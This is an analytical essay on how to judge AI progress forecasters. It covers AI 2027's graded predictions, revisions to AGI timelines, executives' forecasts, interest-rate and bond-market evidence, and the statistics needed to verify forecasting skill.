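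The crowd on Metaculus has beaten a naive baseline on shorter-term questions. Alexander cites figures that the forecaster Vasco Grilo collected on 1,373 yes/no questions, 56 of them about AI, such as whether Google or DeepMind would release a language model to developers by April. The crowd beat Laplace's rule of succession by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 on AI. Its margin on AI was thus about 30% smaller, and Laplace's rule is easier to beat than extrapolating a trend. The crowd's AGI forecasts were much less steady. Its date for a fairly undemanding version of AGI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and then, in spring 2022, dropped below its earlier low after papers that mostly confirmed known trends.

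### Scenarios

A scenario commits its writer to much more than a date. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of AI's next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. Two of the exceptions it lists happened earlier than he predicted. The US limited chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and an AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

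That is an impressive record for 2021, when few people were attempting such forecasts. But the grader, Scott Alexander, had just written another scenario with Kokotajlo and was introducing it to readers. Nobody had listed the story's claims and given each a probability in advance, and the story is famous partly because it turned out well. Kokotajlo's advantage may also have come from paying attention to language models early and extending their trends, which many more people do now.

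The new scenario was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The title misled many readers about the forecast. The authors' single most likely year (the mode) was 2027, but their medians were later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and less in each year after that. The most likely year is then 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 26%, and the median is the end of 2029.

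In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says he and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely outcome for the main points, then had to invent many details they knew were unlikely. A wrong detail therefore doesn't refute the scenario, nor should every correct one count as a success.

### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) turns the scenario's numbers into a measure of speed. For each quantity it estimates how fast reality moved compared with the story, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Some examples show how varied the results were:

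- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion by October. In the scenario, that took until June.

The project estimated that overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. It averaged the predictions within categories, such as computing power or revenue, and then across them, which gave 58 to 66% depending on the type of average. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because computing power was mostly on schedule and accounted for 7 of the 15 predictions. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would need to average only 53% for the overall mean to be 75%. The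 graders reasonably preferred the lower figure, even though it made their own scenario look worse, because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies have.

On time horizons, the grade depended on which prediction the authors counted. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path through their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. The worst problem was the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which nobody can observe directly. One author explained on the blog Second Thoughts that this prediction scored just 17% mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. The same events would have produced a different score under the original estimates.

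The verbal predictions were harder to grade than the numerical ones. The authors took credit for predicting that companies would update their models frequently, since new versions now come out more often. A reader replied that he had taken that to mean daily or weekly retraining and would give it a B. The authors did label one passage an easy prediction because it was already true when they wrote it.

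Lifland and Kokotajlo later added that data up to July 2026 pointed to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, settled on 70 to 90%. Some of the rise came from faster progress, but the list of predictions had also changed. The team dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions on computing power, most of which had gone well. It also left out a prediction about China's largest AI company for lack of data, and split the research speed-up prediction into two. These changes push the grade in different directions, so the two grades aren't comparable. The team admits that its biggest numerical error was on how much the public would worry about AI, which the AI Digest's respondents also got wrong. It also counts the scenario's "China Wakes Up" chapter for mid-2026 as mostly a miss,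 since China doesn't seem to have merged its AI projects.

None of these grades compares the scenario with a naive baseline. A no-change forecast is easy to add because it corresponds to a pace of zero. The scenario is closer to the truth than no change if actual progress covers more than half the predicted distance. Progress covered 65% overall, so the scenario was comfortably closer, but on SWE-bench its error was more than four times that of the no-change forecast.

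A trend line is a harder test, and the choice of average could decide the result. If extending the trends of April 2025 would have predicted 60% of the scenario's progress, the scenario would be closer than the trend only if the actual pace was above 80%. The trend would be much closer at 65%, the project's preferred figure, and still closer at 75%, but the scenario would be closer at 84%. Anyone with the trends of April 2025 could work out the real figure for each measure, which would be much better evidence about the authors' skill than the pace alone.

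### Dates that moved

AI Futures Project's members have also revised their AGI dates in public, and few other forecasters have done so as thoroughly. The table gives their median dates from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and later updates. The members now define AGI strictly, as AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work.

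| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2025, Lifland moved his AGI dates later, partly because he corrected mistakes in the forecasting model and partly because of new evidence that AI helped programmers less than he had thought. In one METR trial, for example, open-source developers took longer when they could use AI tools. Several newspapers then reported a big delay, but they had compared the old most likely year with a new median.

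In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons, including a shorter doubling time for time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years of work to one, based on how impressed he was by one model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a simple extrapolation with a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

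By August the team had a method that doesn't use time horizons. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months, and the uplift needed to replace programmers entirely at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. But he considered 1.04 a rough lower limit for the current uplift. Starting there, uplift minus 1 must grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings and gives spring 2030.

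This method gave similar dates to two others, one based on revenue and one on time horizons, which encouraged the team. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

In November 2026, METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's twofold speed-up. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and put the chance of AGI before 2028, by their strict definition, at between 35% and 65%.

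The team believes that its model was wrong but hasn't settled on why, though an outcome with a 4% chance will sometimes happen even when a model is right. One of its new forecasts keeps the old model but uses only the simulated histories that match the speed-up, which gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Only a small fraction of the histories matched METR's findings, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions that produced them. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

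How surprising this is depends partly on judgement. If the overall speed-up is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation puts AI's own contribution at about 1.2 instead of 1.7. The trend is also less dramatic if the data show a single jump.

If the November forecast is right, Kokotajlo's revisions during 2025 made his forecast worse, because his median was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025. Two large swings within two years suggest that any one of these medians is a weak guide, though changing one's mind isn't a fault. The ranges are more informative. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the automation of programming ran from January 2027 to April 2030, which could easily prove wrong. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so almost nothing in the next few decades could contradict it.

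Since August the team has also stated that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some members had already been assuming this, although the published notes implied otherwise. The assumption is sensible, but if governments or companies deliberately slow AI development, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

### Company leaders

By April 2025, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Those dates have not yet passed, so the evidence comes from company leaders' shorter-term predictions. Todd gives the most favourable assessment, concluding that these were only a little too early. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review that grades statements from many people in and around the industry, found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress.

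The two disagree partly over what counts as wrong. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The review marked this false. Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, 18 months after the prediction. That is only just acceptable by Todd's standard of six to 18 months, but it came a year after Amodei's latest date and applies to only one company.

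Another example is a 2024 post by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, and the review marked the prediction false. As a yes/no forecast, it has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. But AI solved one of the problems only nine months after the deadline. McLau's forecast missed by far less than the median researcher's that December, so it was a much better guide to roughly when this would happen.

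Elon Musk's forecasts show the opposite problem. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said superintelligence might come that year and, if not, would come the next year "for sure". The right baseline for a forecast that stays about a year away is "not next year". That baseline was right about 2025, but it would be right every year until the forecast came true, so its success doesn't show how close AGI is.

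Company forecasts are sometimes too cautious. OpenAI said in 2025 that AI would be capable of very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It then published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Executives who always exaggerated to raise money would be unlikely to have been so cautious about the achievement that impressed people most.

The results of all such reviews depend on which predictions they include. *2025 in AI predictions* describes its collection as a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. Executives who expect an ordinary year rarely say anything quotable. Reviewers could avoid the problem by collecting every dated statement from a fixed list of people, including unremarkable statements, before any of them came due.

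Vague definitions also make unresolved forecasts hard to use. Anthropic expected powerful AI, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but criticizes it for being imprecise and not including intermediate steps that people could check. The post gives a stricter definition and puts the chance of meeting it at about 6%. Readers could score that forecast in 2027, but they could still disagree about what Anthropic meant by matching a Nobel Prize winner.

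### A scorecard without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has one of the longest public forecasting records. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which the authors grade in the next edition. Of the 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, they count 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That is 48% right, or 57% if a partly right prediction earns half a point. The authors never edit the original wording and give a reason for every grade, but they are grading their own predictions, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the ones marked partly right. Of the ten predictions from 2025, five were partly right and only two were fully right.

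Among the predictions made up to 2024, those about products and company behaviour scored 75%, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%. Many of the misses were errors of timing. One prediction from 2018 was that Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, which didn't happen until about 2022. That might count as a success for a scenario, but not for a forecast with a one-year deadline.

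The authors say that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions were of unlikely events. They also say that always predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well. If the 13 partly right predictions count as things that didn't happen, that rule is right on 36 of the 69, or 52%, slightly better than the report's 48%. If each of the 13 is worth half a point to both sides, the rule drops to 43% and the report rises to 57%. Which one does better therefore depends on grades that the authors tell readers to doubt.

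Even a tie could be impressive if the predicted events were unlikely. If each event had only a 20% chance when the authors predicted it, someone picking such events without insight would get about 14 right, compared with the authors' 33. If each had a 50% chance, that person would also be expected to get 33. An independent forecaster could settle this by putting a probability on each new prediction when it appears, and could start now with the 2026 edition's nine predictions for 2027, which are still open.

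## What markets say about AI forecasters

Researchers can compare tipsters with bookmakers' odds and stock pickers with share prices. AI forecasters are harder to test this way, because the largest markets don't trade the arrival of AGI itself. Economists have therefore looked for signs of AGI in prices it should affect, above all interest rates.

### The interest-rate argument

In early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high. The argument has four steps:

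1. People save so that they can spend later. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects to be dead.
2. When people save less, there is less money to lend, and borrowers have to offer a higher real rate.
3. AI could cause explosive economic growth or human extinction. If investors expected either, real rates would rise today.
4. Long-term real rates were low. Either investors expected neither outcome soon, or the market was wrong.

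The formula behind this is r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate and g is economic growth. The discount on the future, ρ, includes the chance of dying, and σ measures how much people dislike being poor now and rich later. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and no real rate in the post's data had exceeded 5%.

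That example assumes everyone is certain about future growth. If that growth is only possible, the effect is much smaller. In an extreme case, money becomes worthless because everyone is either dead or has all they want. If there is a 50% chance of this within ten years, lenders need twice the repayment in the other half of cases. That adds about 7% a year to a ten-year loan but only 2.3% to a 30-year one.

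| Chance that money is worthless by the time the loan is due | Added to the 10-year real rate | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

A milder boom would add less to long-term interest rates, because money would still be worth something. Long-term rates can therefore be evidence against a confident forecast of explosive growth within ten years, but hardly against a forecast that gives it a 10% chance within 30.

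Share prices are even harder to interpret than interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that faster growth raises companies' future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, while a risk of extinction lowers share prices. They prefer interest rates because faster growth and extinction risk both raise them.

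### Objections to the argument

One objection is that growth and real rates haven't reliably moved together. Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) uses a graph from a 2016 study to question former White House economist Stephen Miran's claim that today's high rates reflect rapid growth to come. Chow and colleagues reply that, over a few years, high rates can slow the economy, which hides the effect of growth on rates. In their data, from inflation-linked bonds in four countries, higher long-term real rates did precede faster growth. But the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together, so there are far fewer independent cases than data points, and none involved growth near 30%.

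Another objection is that only a few people might get rich, leaving everyone else with the same reasons to save as now. Chow and colleagues answer that investors influence prices in proportion to their wealth, so the few who expect to be rich would dominate the market.

Critics also doubt that fear of extinction would make people stop saving, since they would need the money if they survived. The best evidence comes from people who learned that their own life expectancy had changed. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both groups adjusted their plans, but they were responding to a known personal risk rather than a disputed forecast about everyone.

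Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI brings goods that nobody can buy today, people might save more to afford them.

Finally, the market could be wrong. The post estimates that investors are then forgoing at least $1 trillion in profit on US government bonds alone. But a trader who bets against long-term rates may have to wait many years for other investors to agree, and can run out of money first.

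### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates depends on much besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied changes in rates. It measured how yields (annual returns) on US government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If a release convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen. Instead, yields on some bonds fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks.

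To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they got a p-value of 0.04 for the 15 trading days on either side of a release, meaning that a result at least as extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect. A second test, which shifted the bond data backwards and forwards in time, gave 0.08. With 30 days on either side, the two tests gave 0.13 and 0.15. This is moderate evidence that yields fell.

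The fall in yields is hard to explain with the simple theory, because it came mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for AGI earlier. In a standard model, it would mean that the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. If those reductions were permanent, 30 releases would have lowered the annual chance by almost three points. That is hard to reconcile with a real rate that began at 1.6%, so either the effects wore off or the model is too simple.

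Yields could also fall for other reasons, even if investors expected AI to speed up growth. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving the households that buy safe bonds expecting to be worse off. The people who gain may also save much of the money, and faster growth could make government debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fall after releases of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and rise after releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

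People have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No", while the July 2026 version of the paper concludes that investors seem to take the possibility seriously. The evidence supports the second reading better if it means only that news about AI moves bond prices. But until economists agree on why yields fall, these movements can't show whether investors side with the forecasters who expect AGI soon.

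### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal since the original post. Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75% in an interview recorded on 31 March (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). By August it was around 3%, close to an 18-year high (Robertson, *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The ten-year real rate, which was 1.6% at the end of 2022, reached 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes (*U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026).

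If AI caused the whole rise in the ten-year rate, the calculation behind the table would imply about a 12% chance that money will be worthless within ten years. Attributing the entire 2.92% rate to AI would give 25%. Lifland and colleagues' 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028 is well above both figures, but it conflicts with them only if AGI would quickly lead to extinction or limitless wealth. Otherwise, someone could consistently expect both AGI in 2027 and ordinary interest rates for years afterwards.

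AI is probably not the only cause. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the rise in ten-year rates since February came from real rates rather than expected inflation, but that leaves several explanations:

- **Borrowing by AI companies.** Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that investment in data centres pushes rates up, though weaker investment in housing offsets this for now.
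- **Government borrowing.** The US deficit is about 6% of GDP. When AI shares fell in early November, Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that long-term yields didn't fall with them, and concluded that deficits were to blame. That is a sensible test but covers only one week.
- **Ordinary growth and central banks.** Investors interviewed by Robertson also pointed to a strong economy, expected rate rises and central banks that no longer buy bonds.

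Borrowing by AI companies makes the argument harder to use than it was in 2023. Companies that expect good profits from data centres will borrow to build them, which pushes rates up even if nobody expects explosive growth. High rates therefore aren't clear evidence that investors expect transformative AI soon, although low rates were fairly clear evidence that they didn't. Short-term movements are also noisy. The ten-year real rate rose by 0.29 points between 6 and 16 November, which on the same calculation would mean that the chance of money becoming worthless had risen by almost three percentage points.

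Halperin thinks interest rates show only that investors don't expect growth of 30% a year within the next five or ten years, and perhaps not within 20. He also says an expected rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect, although such growth would be extraordinary by recent standards.

### Investors who bet on rapid progress

The post suggested that people who thought the market was wrong could bet on real rates rising. That bet has paid off so far. An inflation-linked bond making a single payment after 30 years, bought at the end of 2022, would have lost about a quarter of its real value by August 2026, so someone betting against it would have gained. If deficits caused most of the rise, though, that person was wrong about why rates would go up.

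The hedge fund Situational Awareness is a more famous bet on AI. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a former OpenAI researcher who argued in a 2024 essay of the same name that AGI by 2027 was plausible. AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (31 July 2026) reported that the fund had unwound much of its portfolio after heavy losses. The fund had invested with borrowed money, and its lenders demanded more cash as security when its holdings fell in value. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports that the fund nearly collapsed and sold a large part of its shares to Citadel, another investment firm.

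The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, which implies a gain of about 440% in the first half. Someone who invested at the end of June would have lost almost two-thirds of their money by the end of September.

The right baseline for this record is an index of AI-related shares, such as chip makers, because anyone could have bought one without special insight into AI. The comparison also has to allow for borrowing. Suppose such an index rose by 60% in six months and then fell by 20%. A fund with no insight could have borrowed to hold three times its own money in the index, and reset to that level after six months. Ignoring interest, it would have gained 180% and then lost 60%, leaving it up 12% overall while the index was up 28%. A large gain from borrowed money therefore isn't evidence of skill unless it also beats the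 index with the same borrowing.

The losses don't refute Aschenbrenner's view of AI either. AI companies' revenue was still growing quickly in July, when his fund nearly failed. To make money, he had to be right about AI, about what other investors had already priced in, and about how large a fall the fund could survive.

Even a much better return would be weak evidence of forecasting skill. Shares in chip makers, data-centre owners and AI companies tend to rise and fall together, so holding them all through one boom is close to making a single bet. Moving in and out of AI shares at the right times over several booms and slumps would be much stronger evidence.

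Aschenbrenner has since restructured the fund, describing its new attitude to risk as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." By early August he had already made a new $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that his plans to rebuild the fund include borrowing again.

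### Prediction markets and Metaculus

Prediction markets and forecasting websites ask about AI directly, so readers don't have to guess what moved a bond's price. Their record on AI is still short. In the most relevant published comparison, Grilo's, the Metaculus crowd beat Laplace's rule on AI questions, which is easier than beating a trend. ForecastBench's comparisons with market prices cover many subjects and don't establish how accurate those prices are on AI.

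The Metaculus date for AGI is also a poor summary of what Metaculus forecasters think about progress. The question that Andrews and Farboodi used requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and have general robotic abilities. A model that transforms programming but can't control a robot may hardly move that date. At the time of 13 of the 30 releases, the date moved later, but forecasts on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, became more optimistic on average. Metaculus isn't a betting market, so its forecasts may also respond to news more slowly than market prices do.

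Real-money markets have a different problem with distant dates. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within ten years, and its price is 5 cents. A trader certain that AGI won't arrive can buy the opposite contract for 95 cents and make 5 cents in ten years. The same 95 cents in a government bond at November's yield of 5.12% would earn about 62 cents. Unless the market pays interest on the money it holds, the trader will buy the bond, and the price of the AGI contract will stay too high.

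### What a price cannot test

Nobody could collect on a contract that pays out if AI kills everyone, so its price should be close to zero however likely extinction is. A low price is therefore not evidence against a forecaster who fears extinction. Winnings would be just as useless if AI made everything free. Interest rates avoid part of this problem because people can respond to either prospect by saving less today, which raises rates. But an investor who is alone in expecting extinction can profit from betting on higher rates only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money.

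Bonds extend further into the future than most contracts. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in 2021, and Austria has a 100-year bond with no inflation protection. But a 30-year rate covers the whole period up to 2056, so it can't by itself distinguish a forecast of AGI in 2035 from one in 2050. Comparing bonds of different lengths would help only if investors expected AGI to have a large effect on growth or survival soon after it arrived. Prices are most useful for testing AI forecasters on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as a company's revenue, because traders who are right can still spend their winnings.

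## How forecasting skill could be verified

Reviewers have nearly always compared forecasters of AI progress with simple rules after the results came in, when they already knew which trend had lasted. A test that avoids this isn't hard to design, but collecting enough evidence to draw a conclusion from it is much harder, because so many questions about AI depend on how fast the whole field is moving.

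### Setting up the test

The forecaster and her judges first agree on a baseline, the data that can be used for it, and the date on which to calculate it. The date matters because one new record can shift a trend forecast a lot, as happened with time horizons in spring 2026.

They also need a proper scoring rule, which is one under which a forecaster expects to do best by stating what she really believes. The Brier score is proper. If she believes the chance is p but says q, her expected score on that question is:

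Expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Forecasts can be scored by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes. Without the squaring, the score would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 60% would expect an average gap of 0.48 if she reported 60% and 0.40 if she reported 100%.

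Prizes can undo the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. If only the top few entrants in a large contest win anything, finishing 30th is worth no more than finishing 300th, and entrants can improve their chance of winning by making forecasts more extreme than their beliefs. Judges who want honest probabilities should reward every entrant according to score.

Finally, the judges record every forecast before the outcome is known, so that the forecaster can't leave out the bad ones later. They need a rule for questions she skips (counting the baseline's forecast as hers is one option) and another for questions that turn out to have no clear answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. The paper's own AI system wrote and resolved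 1,499 questions, and an expert checked 100 of them by hand. Three needed to be annulled, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the data, and the system had resolved two others incorrectly.

### How many questions it takes

The judges then compare the forecaster with the baseline question by question. The table shows this comparison for the earlier example of 100 questions, 20 of which resolve yes. The forecaster gives a probability of 40% on 40 of the questions and 6.7% on the other 60, and the baseline is 20% on every question.

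| Her forecast | Outcome | Number of questions | Baseline's squared gap | Her squared gap | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | 16 | 0.64 | 0.36 | +0.28 |
| 40% | No | 24 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 6.7% | Yes | 4 | 0.64 | 0.87 | −0.23 |
| 6.7% | No | 56 | 0.04 | 0.004 | +0.036 |

Her gain averages 0.027 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.135. Over n independent questions, luck typically moves the average by 0.135 ÷ √n. With 100 questions that is 0.0135, half of her real advantage.

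By the usual 5% standard, a result counts as significant if someone with no advantage would land that far from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time. Her average has to be 1.96 times the typical effect of luck to qualify. With 100 questions, a forecaster with exactly her skill would manage this only about half the time. For an 80% chance she needs a further margin of 0.84, which gives:

Number of questions = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.135 ÷ 0.027)² ≈ 200

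Small flaws in the questions increase how many she needs. If the judges got 2% of the answers wrong at random, her measured gain would fall by 8% and she would need about 245 questions.

A forecaster with a smaller advantage needs many more questions. Suppose she can tell the two piles apart only half as well, and gives calibrated probabilities of 30% and 13.3%. A calibrated forecaster's gain equals the average squared distance between her probabilities and the baseline's, so hers is a quarter as large. The standard deviation of the gain per question only halves, so she needs four times as many questions, or about 800. A forecaster who usually stays close to the trend line also needs many questions.

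Verifying skill takes far fewer questions when the forecaster and the baseline answer the same ones. If the first forecaster and the baseline each faced a different random set, differences in difficulty between the sets would add noise, and each would need about 1,070 questions. This is one reason to take seriously Good Judgment's complaint that superforecasters and AI systems had answered different questions on ForecastBench.

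Other estimates are in the same range. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a blog post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, suggests that it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell forecasters apart reliably. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. In a simulation for Metaculus, *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, one forecaster knew every true probability and the other was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Over 50 independent questions, the worse forecaster finished ahead about 24% of the time.

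Few AI forecasting contests come close to these numbers. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 had about a dozen questions, and the 2022 tournament had 38 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, only some of them about AI.

### Many questions, one rate of progress

Writing more questions would solve the problem if the questions were independent. If they aren't, what matters is their effective number, as with the stock market gurus' overlapping predictions. When every pair of gains has the same correlation r, the formula is:

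Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1 ÷ r and never passes it.

| Correlation between gains | 200 questions are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would look negligible in most research, makes 200 questions equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. It would cut the forecaster's chance of proving her skill from 80% to about 9%. Reaching an effective number of 200 would require a correlation below 0.005, however many questions were asked.

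Judges who ignored the correlation and treated the 200 questions as independent would too often credit forecasters with skill they don't have, which is a worse mistake than missing real skill. A forecaster with no advantage would appear significantly better than the baseline about a third of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

A forecaster's gains over the trend are likely to be correlated across AI questions, because a fast or slow year affects many of them at once. Suppose an optimist always forecasts somewhat more progress than the trend and has no other insight. She beats the trend on 70% of questions in a fast year and 30% in a slow year. If fast and slow years are equally likely, the correlation between her results on any two questions is 0.2² ÷ 0.5² = 0.16, and even 1,000 questions provide only about as much evidence as six independent ones. Her chance of beating the trend on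 at least 70 out of 100 questions is more than one in four. Treating the questions as independent would put that chance at about one in 25,000.

Forecasting questions on varied subjects aren't necessarily independent. Bosse and colleagues checked their questions by having an AI model compare random pairs within each topic, and it rated 70% of the pairs as completely different. This check is sensible for court cases and hurricanes, which were among the 12 topics, but less so for AI, which wasn't. A question about mathematics scores would look completely different from one about software revenue, yet a single better model could determine the answers to both.

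Judges can remove much of the shared effect of overall progress by asking comparative questions, such as which of two benchmark scores will rise more in a year. Optimism about AI gives a forecaster no edge on these questions, since fast progress raises both scores. A forecaster who did well would have shown knowledge of which tasks are easy or hard for AI. But comparative questions leave out the overall rate of progress, which is what people most want to know when they ask about AGI.

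For forecasts of the overall rate of progress, the effective sample size is closer to the number of years than the number of questions. Suppose a forecaster can say correctly in 80% of years whether progress will be faster or slower than the trend, where a coin toss would be right in half. She would need 16 years to have about an 80% chance of passing a test that a coin-tosser would pass less than 5% of the time. Using quarters instead of years wouldn't speed this up much, because a fast quarter usually follows another fast one. It is very unlikely that anyone will prove this kind of skill before the earlier predicted dates for AGI.

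### Lucky winners

The calculations so far apply to one forecaster chosen in advance, but in practice people notice forecasters after they have done well. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 421 respondents. If none of them had any skill, and each took a test that an unskilled person has a 5% chance of passing, about 21 would pass.

One remedy is a stricter test. To keep the chance that at least one of 421 people passes by luck at about 5%, each person's chance of passing by luck has to be about 0.01%. The forecaster in the example would then need about 520 questions instead of 200.

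The simpler remedy is to test the winners again on new questions from a later period. Of the 21 people who passed by luck, about one would pass a second test. In the next table, we assume instead that 21 of the 421 people have skill and that each has an 80% chance of passing each test.

| Stage | Skilled people left | Unskilled people left | Share with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | 21 | 400 | 5% |
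| After one test | 17 | 20 | 46% |
| After two tests | 13 | 1 | 93% |

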